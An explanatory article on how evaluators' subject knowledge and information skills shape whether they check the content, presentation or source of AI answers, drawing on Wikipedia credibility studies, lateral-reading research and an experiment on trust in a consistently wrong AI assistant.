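# How an evaluator's expertise changes what gets checked in AI answers

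## What can be checked in an answer, and what does each check require?

An evaluator is a person who judges the answers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some evaluators are paid to do this and others do it in passing, and they differ in how much they know about the subject of an answer. A non-expert is an evaluator who lacks knowledge of that subject, whatever else they know. Research on how people read online texts, much of it older than today's chatbots, suggests that people who know a subject judge a text largely by whether its content is right, while non-experts rely on how the text looks and where it came from. If the same is true of AI answers, it affects more than the individual reader, because developers use human judgements to rank and train AI models, and those judgements will not reveal errors that evaluators overlook.

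### Who evaluates AI answers

Paid raters do much of the work. In the document that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4.8, the developer Anthropic wrote that it engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. Adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour. In preference selection, a rater reads two answers to the same request and votes for the better one. A developer can use these preference votes to adjust a model so that answers like the winning ones become more likely. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, which reported that companies hired thousands of people to write and grade answers for chatbots such as ChatGPT. The resulting chatbots were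 good at sounding smart but not reliable enough to be very useful.

Ordinary users also judge answers on LMArena, a public website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes feed a leaderboard, and the site's operators tell users that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which models they release. The investment research firm Sacra put the total at 82 million votes by June 2026, with 10 million visitors a month.

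Developers also pay specialists, and have been shifting toward them. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes freelancers with a background in software engineering who compare code from two models and choose the version they prefer, spending about an hour on each task. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its recruits come from medicine, law, banking and consulting. Fortune (2026) reported that they write test tasks and the lists of criteria developers use to grade a model's attempts.

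### Content, presentation and origin

The terms for what all these people can check come from research on Wikipedia. In 2011 Teun Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen, psychologists at the University of Twente, proposed the 3S-model, named after the semantic, surface and source features of a text. Lucassen reprinted their 2011 article alongside later studies in *Trust in Online Information* (2013).

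Semantic features are properties of the content, namely whether it is accurate, neutral and free of important omissions. Surface features are properties of the presentation, such as length, formatting, fluency or the number of references. Source features concern where the text came from, such as the reputation of a website or, for an AI answer, of the model that produced it.

Lucassen and Schraagen showed people a Wikipedia article about car engines, asked whether they trusted it and invited them to explain why. "I found some factual errors in the article" is a semantic reason. "Poor language, few references supporting the propositions" is a surface reason. "This is from Wikipedia, which is mostly quite accurate" is a source reason, which a person could give without having read the article.

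In this literature, credibility is a property of the text, roughly its believability. Trust is something the reader does, and it is risky because the reader comes to depend on information that may be wrong. A reader who verified every relevant aspect of a text would be certain and would no longer need trust. No reader does this, so every judgement rests on some selection of features. The 3S-model describes which features a given reader can select.

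### What each check requires

Earlier theories had already held that such judgements depend on the reader. B. J. Fogg had argued that a feature affects a judgement only if the reader notices and interprets it. Miriam Metzger had argued that how thoroughly readers evaluate information depends on their motivation and ability. She treated ability as one general skill, knowing how to evaluate online information, which Lucassen and Schraagen later divided into two.

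Semantic checks require domain expertise, which is knowledge of the text's subject, because the reader has to compare the text's statements with what they already know. Surface checks draw on information skills, which are the general ability to find, compare and assess information on any subject. These skills include knowing how features of presentation relate to quality, for instance that references suggest some research behind a text. Checking the source requires neither domain expertise nor information skills, only some earlier experience with that source. It is the passive option, because the reader relies on that experience instead of examining the text. Each new judgement then adds to the reader's experience.

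In the 2011 diagram, the arrows between readers and features meant only that some relationship existed. Lucassen, Muilwijk and colleagues (2013), in *Topic Familiarity and Information Skills in Online Credibility Evaluation*, redrew it so that each arrow means a characteristic of the reader *enables* the use of a kind of feature. It follows that only the features a reader can use will influence that reader's trust. In the paper's example, a college student with decent information skills but no knowledge of the topic will probably trust a long article with plenty of references and images, even if it contains factual errors. The new diagram also renamed the final box from "trust judgment", which could mean either the process of judging or its result, to "trust".

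### One false sentence, three evaluators

For the 2011 experiment, the researchers planted errors in articles from the Dutch Wikipedia. One article correctly stated that manufacturers use V-shaped engines where space is an issue, because they take up less of it than an inline engine (all cylinders in one row) or a boxer engine (cylinders lying flat on opposite sides) of the same capacity. The researchers changed the passage to say that V-engines mostly go into vehicles "in which space is not an issue", because their diagonal cylinders make them larger than the other two types.

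The researchers altered facts so that no statement in an article contradicted another. The false claim here even comes with a reason that fits it, so looking for inconsistencies will not expose the error. The reader has to know, or work out, how much room a V-engine needs.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why some cars have V-engines. The chatbot replies with three fluent paragraphs, the second of which contains a false sentence. The reply ends with two references, one to a car magazine's website and one to an engineering handbook. A mechanic, a librarian and a casual reader each look it over.

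| Evaluator | Content (semantic) | Presentation (surface) | Origin (source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Knows that a V-engine is the compact choice and can see that the claim is backwards | Sees clear prose and two references | Past experience with the chatbot and perhaps with the magazine |
| Librarian | Has nothing to compare the claim with | Can ask how recent the references are, whether they are first-hand, and whether either belongs to this particular claim | Past experience with the chatbot; knows the handbook's publisher |
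| Casual reader | Has nothing to compare the claim with | Notices that the answer is well written and has references | Remembers whether the chatbot has been right before |

Only the mechanic's check bears directly on the error. The librarian asks good questions, but the answer could pass all of them and still be wrong about the engine, because a recent handbook from a respected publisher may contain nothing that supports the sentence. The casual reader counts the two references in the answer's favour simply because they are there.

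There is evidence that people in the trade can recognise such errors. Lucassen and Schraagen showed two garage owners the original and altered statements side by side, and the owners identified which were correct with 92.3% accuracy. The mechanic has a harder task, with only one version of the text and no warning that anything in it is false.

The librarian could also open the handbook and look for the passage. This would check the content using someone else's knowledge, and it does not clearly fit into the 3S-model. In the experiments behind the model, readers had to stay on the page, because the 2011 participants saw a screenshot whose links did not work and the 2013 participants were not allowed to leave the article. Evaluators of AI answers can often look things up, so a determined librarian could check more than the table shows.

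Origin is harder to establish for a chatbot's answer than for an encyclopedia article. Lucassen points out that online sources are often layered, meaning that information passes through several hands before it reaches the reader. The engine answer has at least two layers, the AI model and the works in its reference list, and a good opinion of the handbook is no reason to trust a sentence that the model wrote. LMArena deliberately hides the upper layer by withholding the models' names to reduce bias. Voters then have only content and presentation to judge, and those who don't know the subject must rely mostly on presentation.

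### Being able to check and actually checking

Expertise makes some checks possible, but it doesn't determine which ones a person makes. A mechanic still sees the tidy paragraphs and the references, and they may well have an effect. Lucassen and Schraagen did not expect experts to stop noticing surface features, and many of the car experts in their study gave surface or source reasons for their trust. People also don't always apply the relevant knowledge they have. Lucassen and Schraagen suspected that some of their experts had skimmed the article, recognised a few true statements and inferred that the rest was sound.

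People can attempt a semantic check without expertise, but they need expertise for it to work. The high-school students whom Lucassen and colleagues asked to think aloud often tried to judge the content of articles on topics they knew nothing about. One of them reasoned, "It doesn't ring a bell, it could be true."

The two kinds of ability can also support each other. A specialist knows which journals are best in the field, and so learns more from a reference list than a skilled outsider would. In the engine case, the mechanic may know that the handbook is the standard work, or that the magazine is unreliable on technical details.

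Lucassen and colleagues argue that both semantic checks, which test the content, and surface checks can be quick or slow. Recognising a fact learned earlier is a quick semantic check, as when a mechanic reads that V-engines are for vehicles with room to spare and sees at once that this is wrong. A semantic check can be slow when it is at the edge of what the evaluator knows. Someone who repairs car electronics but has never thought much about engine layouts might reason that six cylinders in a row make a longer engine than two rows of three, so the V-engine should fit a smaller space. Among surface checks, counting the references takes a second, while assessing the quality of every reference takes much longer. Source checks tend to be quick because they don't involve examining the text.

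The time an evaluator spends on an answer is a poor guide to what they checked. For example, they may spend half an hour checking only the references.

### Expertise is relative to the question

Domain expertise, in this sense, depends on both the person and the question. Information skills carry over from one subject to another, but knowledge of a subject mostly doesn't. A physicist who would spot a wrong sign in an equation is a non-expert on contract law, and has to treat an AI answer about breach of contract much as the casual reader treats the one about engines.

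In the 2013 study, researchers telephoned each participant a few days ahead to ask what topics did and didn't interest them, then gave each one five articles on familiar topics and five on unfamiliar ones. Participants attended more to content when they knew the topic. An interest in the topic was enough to produce this shift, even in people who weren't authorities on it.

A label such as "specialist" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows what the specialist is rating. Software engineers are experts when they compare two pieces of code, but most of them would be non-experts if the next task were tax advice. On a public voting site, the match between person and question is left to chance, and may be worse than chance, since people often ask a chatbot about something because they do not know the answer.

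Company policy can require paid raters to judge answers they lack the knowledge to check. Contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, who rate answers from Google's model Gemini, could once skip requests far outside their field. For example, a doctor could skip a question about law, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported, based on internal correspondence, that Google had withdrawn this option. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* quotes the new guideline: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." The contractors rate truthfulness, among other things, but one with no scientific background who is given a niche question about cardiology will have little besides the answer's presentation and origin to base a rating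 on.

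## How do experts and novices differ when they judge a text?

Expertise changes what people notice in a problem. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked experts and novices to group physics problems by how similar their solutions were. Lucassen reports that the groupings hardly overlapped. Novices grouped problems by the objects in them, so they put a problem about a block on an inclined plane with others about blocks on inclined planes. Experts grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, so they might put the same block problem with one about a stretched spring because both require conservation of energy.

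Seeing the principle is not always an advantage. In 1984 Beth Adelson tested undergraduates and teaching fellows on computer programs. The teaching fellows did better on questions about what a program does, but the undergraduates did better on questions about how it works.

Lucassen and Schraagen expected a similar split when people decide whether to trust a text, with experts judging it by its accuracy and novices by its presentation and origin. The analogy is loose because the physics task was about similarity, not truth, and someone can sort problems well without being good at catching false statements. The researchers planted false statements to test whether experts would catch them.

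### Errors planted in articles about cars

Their 2011 experiment, the source of the V-engine example, took place online with 657 Dutch and Belgian volunteers. The 317 who worked in the car industry or considered cars a hobby counted as experts. Most of them came from forums for car enthusiasts, while the 340 novices came mainly from general forums. Each person read one Wikipedia article of about 600 words on V-engines, boxer engines or twin turbos.

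The article came in one of four versions, assigned at random: the original, one in which the researchers had falsified a quarter of the concepts, one in which they had falsified half, and one with errors in half of the concepts and in the opening definition. In that last version, the article on twin turbos began by calling them diesel engines. In the instructions, the researchers said only that they wanted an opinion on the article, because a warning about credibility might have made people read unnaturally closely. Afterwards, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the information, without being able to look back at the text.

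| Version of the article | Experts who trusted it | Novices who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.2% (60 of 73) | 69.8% (60 of 86) |
| Errors in 25% of concepts | 79.3% (65 of 82) | 59.5% (47 of 79) |
| Errors in 50% of concepts | 71.3% (57 of 80) | 69.0% (60 of 87) |
| Errors in 50% of concepts and in the definition | 64.6% (53 of 82) | 72.7% (64 of 88) |

(The published count for experts in the third row is 57 of 79, but both the percentage and the total number of experts imply 80.)

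Experts' trust fell with each worse version of the text. Novices' trust dipped in the second version, for reasons Lucassen and Schraagen could not identify, and was highest in the worst one. When they tested each group separately, the probability of differences at least this large arising by chance was .05 for experts, right at the conventional threshold, and .30 for novices. They concluded that errors lower experts' trust but do not affect novices' trust.

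The evidence for the expert result is stronger than the published test suggests, because that test does not account for the order of the versions. A test for a steady decline, calculated from the same counts and treating the versions as equally spaced, gives a p-value of about .006.

The contrast between the groups is less certain. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not establish that the groups differ. That requires comparing the two changes directly, which Lucassen and Schraagen did not report doing. The following figures are new calculations from their counts. Between the original and the worst version, expert trust fell by 17.6 percentage points and novice trust rose by 3.0, a gap of about 20 points. The standard error (a measure of how much the estimate is likely to vary by chance) is about 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from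 roughly 1 point to 40. Experts and novices probably did respond differently, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The result also depends on the version with the false definition. When the original is compared with the version that had errors in half of its concepts but a correct definition, the gap is only about 10 points, with the same standard error.

Nearly two thirds of the experts trusted the worst version, which is more striking than the contrast. Some of them may not have been very expert. The researchers acknowledge that two questions about job and hobby can't guarantee knowledge of engines, and someone can love cars but know little about crankshaft angles. The errors could be found, since 62% of them were explicitly mentioned by at least one participant. But that figure pools hundreds of readers, so we can't infer much from it about what any one of them would catch.

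People also had little reason to read carefully, since they gained nothing by it and did not know they would be asked about trust. Even the worst article was correct about half of its concepts, so an expert who skimmed it could still recognise plenty of true statements. The question allowed only yes or no, so a reader who had spotted a mistake but thought the article broadly sound might well have answered yes.

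Experts also trusted the original more often than novices did (82% vs. 70%). Lucassen and Schraagen suggest that the article confirmed what experts already knew, while novices lacked the knowledge to check it that way. Some novices were cautious because they knew their limits. "A lot of terms are used which I don't understand," one wrote, and added that they could therefore be wrong. Such caution protects readers from bad articles but also leads them to reject good ones. In this experiment, novices rejected both at about the same rate.

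### The reasons readers gave

About four in five participants explained their answer. The researchers sorted each explanation by its main reason, and when two researchers sorted the same explanations, they mostly agreed.

| Main reason | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Content (semantic) | 38.2% | 6.7% |
| Presentation (surface) | 32.8% | 47.9% |
| Origin (source) | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| Other | 3.8% | 11.7% |

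Experts cited a text's content to justify their judgments almost six times as often as novices did. This was the clearest difference in the experiment, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it. Some experts were very specific: "There never was a Boxer engine in the Alfa Romeo 156."

Even so, 58% of the experts cited the article's presentation or origin as a reason for their judgment. These were identical in all four versions, so anyone who relied on them had no reason to trust the bad articles less. This partly explains why expert trust fell only modestly. Origin was an especially poor guide, because people cited Wikipedia about equally often as a reason to trust the article and as a reason not to.

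People's explanations are an imperfect record of what swayed them, because people wrote them after answering and may have preferred reasons that seemed more respectable. A car enthusiast, for example, may rather cite "this fits with my own knowledge" than a tidy layout. However, the reasons people gave are consistent with how much they trusted the text, which lends some support to both measures.

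### Thinking aloud

Asking people to talk while they read shows more of how they judge a text. Lucassen and colleagues did this in 2013 with 13 high-school pupils, 12 undergraduates and 15 PhD students, whom they took to represent rising levels of information skills. Each person judged ten Wikipedia articles, half of them on familiar topics. The researchers classified every remark about credibility as concerning either content or presentation.

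This time the researchers chose better and poorer articles using the grades that Wikipedia's editors assign, which mostly reflect length, completeness, images and references. The Dutch Wikipedia, which the pupils read, has few such grades, so the researchers applied the criteria themselves. They planted no errors, and a poorer article was likely to be short and unfinished rather than false. The study can therefore show whether readers respond to visible signs of quality, but not whether familiarity helps them detect mistakes.

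| Group | Remarks about content, familiar topics | Remarks about content, unfamiliar topics | Remarks about references | Trust in better articles (1–7) | Trust in poorer articles (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school pupils | 63.4% | 50.7% | 0.5% | 5.69 | 4.74 |
| Undergraduates | 41.6% | 23.4% | 28.4% | 5.76 | 4.52 |
| PhD students | 43.1% | 26.5% | 33.4% | 5.37 | 4.84 |

Familiarity raised the share of remarks about content in every group. Each person served as their own comparison, so this is better evidence for the effect of knowledge than the car experiment, where experts and novices were different people who may have differed in other ways. However, the statistical test treated remarks as independent, although many came from the same person, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

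The pupils talked about content more than anyone else, even on unfamiliar topics, where they had little to compare it with. The number of remarks about content therefore measures how often readers tried to judge it, not how often they succeeded. On unfamiliar topics, the older students turned to things they could assess, especially references, which the pupils almost never mentioned.

Undergraduates and PhD students, who had stronger information skills than the pupils, used surface features more than the pupils did, but did not differ from each other. The study cannot separate the effect of skills from that of age, because the pupils were about 14 and the PhD students about 27.

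Lucassen and colleagues report that only the two more skilled groups trusted better articles more. But pupils rated the better articles 0.95 points higher than the poorer ones on average, and PhD students only 0.53 points higher. The pupils' difference was not statistically significant because their ratings of the poorer articles varied far more. With 13 pupils, this is weak evidence that they ignored quality. The result is equally consistent with some pupils responding strongly to quality and others not at all.

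### References that had nothing to do with the article

Another experiment in Lucassen's dissertation examined how college students use references. In it, 23 students rated their trust in Wikipedia articles about comets, infrared light, volcanoes and the core of the Linux operating system. For half of the articles each student saw, the researchers had swapped the references for those of an unrelated article. "Comet" had the references from the article on the Pope, and "Infrared" had those from the article on Triceratops. The researchers also varied the length of the list, from about five references to about 25.

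Afterwards, 17 of the 23 students said they had paid attention to references. Only six had noticed that half of the articles had irrelevant references, and nine had noticed that the lists differed in length. Lucassen and colleagues call this reference blindness, meaning that readers consider references important but are mostly satisfied if there are some. The casual reader in the engine example, who counts two references in the answer's favour, behaves much like these university students, who had been told to judge credibility.

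Average trust fell from 5.72 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale when the references were irrelevant, which is surprising given how few people noticed. If only those six had reacted, each would have had to lower their ratings by about three and a half points. Some students may have felt that something was wrong without being able to say what. But everyone saw the articles with proper references first and those with irrelevant references last, so the drop might partly reflect tiredness or a growing suspicion that the experiment involved a trick.

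List length had a smaller effect, 5.46 against 5.07. When the researchers split the students by how much they trusted Wikipedia in general, relevance affected the distrustful half and length affected the trusting half. They inferred that people read references when they are suspicious and only glance at them when they are confident. The idea is sensible, but the groups were tiny, and the effect of relevance on the trusting half only just missed significance.

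### Origin matters to people who know the subject

In a study by Lucassen and Schraagen, students relied more on a text's source when they knew the topic, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The study showed 41 students eight Wikipedia articles, either in Wikipedia's own layout or as plain Word documents that gave no hint of their origin. On unfamiliar topics, knowing the source made no detectable difference to trust. On familiar topics, students trusted an article less when they could see that it came from Wikipedia, but only if the article was poor. Average trust in those poor articles was 4.13 with the Wikipedia layout and 5.02 without it.

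The researchers suggest that students who knew something about a topic doubted whether Wikipedia's anonymous authors knew more than they did, whereas students who knew nothing about it could assume that the authors knew more. They also think the source matters most when the text itself leaves room for doubt. Both explanations are post hoc, and only two of the articles on familiar topics were poor, "Classical conditioning" and "Birthday". Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each kind of reader relies on only one kind of feature. Some knowledge of a subject can make a reader more sensitive to the source, particularly when that knowledge is not enough to tell whether the text is right.

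### Experts and consumers on whole websites

All of these experiments used Wikipedia, where articles look much alike. Design varies far more on the wider web, and two companion studies from 2002 give an idea of how much that matters.

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) asked 2,684 people, recruited through charities, to compare two live websites of the same type and choose the more credible one. Participants could also comment on their choice. Of the 2,440 comments, 46.1% mentioned the look of the site, far more than any other feature, and 14.3% mentioned accuracy. A few people could check accuracy because they happened to know the facts. One, an AOL Time Warner employee, confirmed that a news article about the company had quoted an internal memo correctly.

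Although people emphasized looks, some distrusted glossy sites that seemed to be the work of a marketing team. Fogg and colleagues suspect that people first judge whether a site looks professional, leave if it doesn't, and consider other features if it does.

In the companion study, *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, Stanford, Tauber and colleagues (2002) asked eight health experts and seven finance experts to rank the same ten sites in their own field. The experts mentioned design much less often than consumers did. It appeared in 7.6% of the health experts' comments, compared with 41.8% of consumers' comments on health sites. For finance, the figures were 16.4% and 54.6%.

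The experts instead mentioned different things depending on their field. Finance experts wrote about how much educational material a site offered, whether the company's motive was to sell, and whether the information was biased. Health experts wrote most often about reputation (43.9% of their comments) and whether a site cited its sources (25.8%). All eight health experts ranked the site of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, first. One explained, "I don't have to look at their Web site (although I did!)" to trust it.

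Stanford and colleagues describe the experts as careful judges of content, but the health experts mostly judged content by who was behind it. They mentioned accuracy itself in 1.5% of their comments, and the finance experts never mentioned it. Consumers mentioned it more often, in 18.7% of comments on health sites and 8.0% on finance sites. The experts' figures are low partly because the expert study coded remarks about cited sources separately, and partly because even a doctor can't verify a site with thousands of pages and needs a shortcut.

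The experts' shortcuts were better informed, though. One expert looked up the panel behind the site of Dr. Koop, a former US Surgeon General, and noted that none of its three doctors seemed to be in practice. A layperson could have found the same page but might not have thought to ask whether the doctors were practicing. Because experts can also use their domain expertise to assess a source, it is too simple to say that experts judge content and non-experts judge everything else.

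The two groups ranked the sites similarly, though for different reasons. In each field, the experts' and consumers' rankings differed by at most one position for seven of the ten sites. Good design and good information probably tend to go together on real websites, since an organisation that can pay for one can often pay for the other. Judging by looks then works well enough, except when a site has one without the other. This seems to have been the case with ShareBuilder, an online broker that consumers ranked third and experts seventh. Experts complained that it gave one-sided information and pushed people to trade often. Consumers found it clear and well organised, and one approvingly compared it to a bank advertisement.

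These rankings can't show who was right, because Stanford and colleagues assumed that specialists would be better judges and did not measure the accuracy of the sites separately. Some of the difference between the groups may also be due to effort rather than expertise. Experts gave their names, received $100 with another $100 for charity, and worked through ten sites, while consumers could stay anonymous, saw two sites and earned nothing for themselves.

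### People with something at stake

In *Please advise* (2007), Elizabeth Sillence and Pam Briggs, psychologists at Northumbria University, press this objection by pointing out that the people in the 2002 consumer study may not have been "genuine" consumers, meaning people with their own reason to seek health or financial advice. Someone who knows little about a topic may feel unable to comment on the content and fall back on the design, which anyone can have an opinion about.

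Sillence and Briggs instead held discussion groups with people who had a stake in the subject. Forty-two had recently seen a financial adviser or wanted financial advice, and another 42 had a real interest in a particular health topic. They followed these groups with a large questionnaire for people who had used online advice. These people described signs of trustworthiness similar to those experts used. Sillence and Briggs favour a two-stage account in which people quickly sift sites by appearance, then examine the remaining few more carefully before acting on the advice. On that view, many of the 2002 consumers may never have got past the first stage.

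Discussion groups record what people say they look for, which is often more rigorous than what they do. Fogg and colleagues had already run into this problem. In an earlier national poll, Americans had called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, yet fewer than 1% of the comments in the 2002 study mentioned one. The Northumbria finding is therefore good evidence that people with a real need know what an expert would look at, but weaker evidence that they look at it themselves.

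Being motivated to check a text is different from having the knowledge to judge it. Someone with a sick relative may find out who wrote an article and who paid for it, but that motivation won't help them notice that a dose is wrong. For that they need someone else's knowledge, which some people do seek out. Sillence et al. (2019) found that patients' own stories on a health website could increase trust in it, but only if users had first corroborated the information elsewhere. This mattered less in the United Kingdom, because people who already knew the website felt less need to check.

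## Can skill in checking sources make up for not knowing the subject?

Someone who can't tell whether a dose is right can still ask who recommends it. Bromme (2022), in *Informiertes Vertrauen in Wissenschaft* ("Informed trust in science"), distinguishes two ways to evaluate a claim. In first-hand evaluation, readers ask "What is true?" and compare the claim with their own observations and knowledge. In second-hand evaluation, they ask "Whom can I believe?" and judge whether the people making the claim deserve trust.

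Bromme's example is whether mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 could have long-term effects on a person's genes. Scientists agree that the vaccines do not, but someone without training in the field cannot confirm this. They can sensibly say that they don't understand mRNA vaccines but trust what Germany's public health institute says about them. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people in this way.

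People still prefer to judge claims first-hand, and tend to consider the source only when a claim conflicts with what they already believe. Easy explanations strengthen this habit through what Bromme calls the "easiness effect", in which lay readers who find a scientific text easy to understand become less likely to seek further expert advice. These readers understand the explanation, but not the wider research needed to tell whether it is true. Chatbots are very good at writing easy explanations, so a non-expert who has understood one may well feel that they have checked it.

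Second-hand evaluation also takes some skill, because an expert can mislead a reader by being mistaken or by having something to sell. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked people to read a blog post by a fictitious scientist and rate the scientist on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three groups: expertise, integrity (honesty and adherence to scientific standards) and benevolence (concern for other people).

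Lay people seem able to work out which experts to ask. Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm tested 98 undergraduates and found them quite good at matching topics to the right kind of scientist, according to WAMC's *We may not need an electorate of scientists* (2016). It is harder to tell whether a particular source is what it appears to be.

### Fact checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew observed 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates thinking aloud as they judged live websites. Participants could go anywhere on the internet. The researchers had not chosen them for their knowledge of the websites' subjects, so the study largely tested how well people can judge websites without that knowledge.

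One task was to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and is the largest professional body of paediatricians in the world. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against programmes that focus on particular groups of bullied pupils.

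Another task concerned an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site belonged to the Employment Policies Institute, which described itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both the institute and minimumwage.com, but neither website disclosed this. In a third task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against California's rules on teacher tenure.

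| Measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Understanding of the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Understanding of minimumwage.com, before any prompt (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Quality of answer about the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

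Every fact checker considered the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two organisations, and 60% of the students chose the College.

The fact checkers did better because they soon left the College's page to look up the organisation behind it. One spent eight seconds on the page before searching for the organisation's name, reading its Wikipedia entry and finding the reports that the entry cited. When he returned to the article, he understood that its advice not to single out any group was probably about gay pupils. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs instead of reading down the page. Fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, compared with 88 seconds for the historians who left it. Two historians never left.

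Fact checkers were not always faster. In the lawsuit task, students found the funder's name fastest, in an average of 1 minute 42 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 8 seconds for fact checkers. But many students took the name from the first site that gave it, which in some cases was partisan. Fact checkers read through the search results before clicking on anything and then confirmed the name elsewhere.

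### Why the historians fell for it

Historians routinely ask who wrote a document and why. They did so in this study too, but most looked for the answers on the page itself, where the site's owner controls everything. The College's site had an official-looking logo, a web address ending in .org, an article signed by a doctor, an abstract and a list of references. One historian concluded that it was "pretty reliable" without leaving the page.

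Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references, and one said they were all to professional journals, but the ten references included two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary. The college students in Lucassen's experiment on references had made much the same mistake. Even scholars who work with footnotes for a living can treat a list of references as a sign of quality without reading it closely.

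Wineburg and McGrew attribute the mistakes to judging by resemblance, since the site looked the way people expect a medical site to look. Their account also points to habits formed in archives, where most historians still work. One historian spent nearly three of the five minutes allowed for the lawsuit task on the original court brief, which would be the right place to begin a history of the case but never named the funder. Others tried to read laterally but searched badly. One put a space in the name of minimumwage.com and got results from the organisation she was investigating.

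Two of the historians worked much like fact checkers, so the habit is not limited to one profession. The groups were small, and the researchers had picked some sites whose backers were hard to identify, which is where leaving the page helps most. They also scored participants on finding out who was behind a site, not on judging whether an article was accurate. An article paid for by restaurant owners could still be correct about wages in Denmark. Lateral reading helps a reader judge how much to trust the source, and the reader then has to infer how much to trust the claim.

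### Teaching people to read laterally

The skill can be taught, at least in the short term. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared sections of a first-year civics course at a public university in the northeastern United States. In five sections, 136 students had six class sessions and three online assignments on how to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find its original source and investigate who was making it. In four other sections, 94 students took the usual civics course. Each of the four instructors taught both versions, so better teaching is less likely to explain the result.

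On a test in week ten, the students who had learned lateral reading were more likely than the others to use it and to judge correctly whether online content was trustworthy. Students who attempted more of the assignments benefited more, but prior knowledge about the media made no difference. Some students still did not read laterally on any problem.

Because the comparison group learned nothing about evaluating websites, the trial can't show that lateral reading works better than other methods, such as the checklists that many libraries recommend. It also can't show whether the habit lasts, because the test came only about two weeks after the last lessons. Brodsky and colleagues report that an earlier pilot study with only two teaching sessions produced modest gains.

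### An AI answer has no "About" page

Lateral reading works on websites because an organisation usually has a fairly stable character. Once readers know what the American College of Pediatricians stands for, they know something about every article on its site. An AI model has a reputation too, but the same model produces both right and wrong answers, often in the same confident tone. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 tax questions correctly. A user who knows this has good reason to trust the model in general, but can't tell from this which ten answers are wrong.

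Lucassen raised the same problem with Wikipedia. He argued that readers can transfer their trust in a source to a piece of information only if the source's quality is stable over time. Otherwise, readers who trust the source will accept its occasional bad articles, and readers who distrust it will miss many good ones.

Wikipedia's readers get some help from the page, because a poor article often looks poor. In Lucassen's experiment with and without the Wikipedia layout, students rated better articles as more trustworthy than poorer ones whether or not they could see the source (5.34 against 4.30 with the layout, 5.60 against 4.74 without it). A chatbot's wrong answer, however, can be as long and polished as a right one.

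In the same experiment, only students who knew the topic marked down a poor article for coming from Wikipedia, perhaps because the others assumed its writers knew more than they did. If people assume the same about a chatbot, those who most need to question its answers will be the least inclined to, but a study of Wikipedia can't confirm this.

The techniques that Brodsky and colleagues taught only partly work on chatbot answers. Investigating the source of an answer turns up information about the model or its developer, which is the same for every answer. Users can't do even this on a voting site that hides the models' names. Tracing a claim to its original source works if the answer cites one. Looking for trusted coverage works if somebody has written about the claim, as many people have about V-engines. But users often ask about their own contract, symptoms or computer code, and the chatbot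 writes an answer for that one request, which nobody else has reviewed. There may be no page on the same question.

### When an assistant keeps being wrong

People could instead learn from experience and stop relying on an assistant that gives bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

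The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time, or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer. A second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that nobody told them the correct answers.

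In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one participants had been very unsure about. The third experiment made persuasion harder by using the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong on the fifth question. This time the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Assistant previously always right | Half right | Always wrong |
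|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question. With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without it, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% is well within what chance could produce.)

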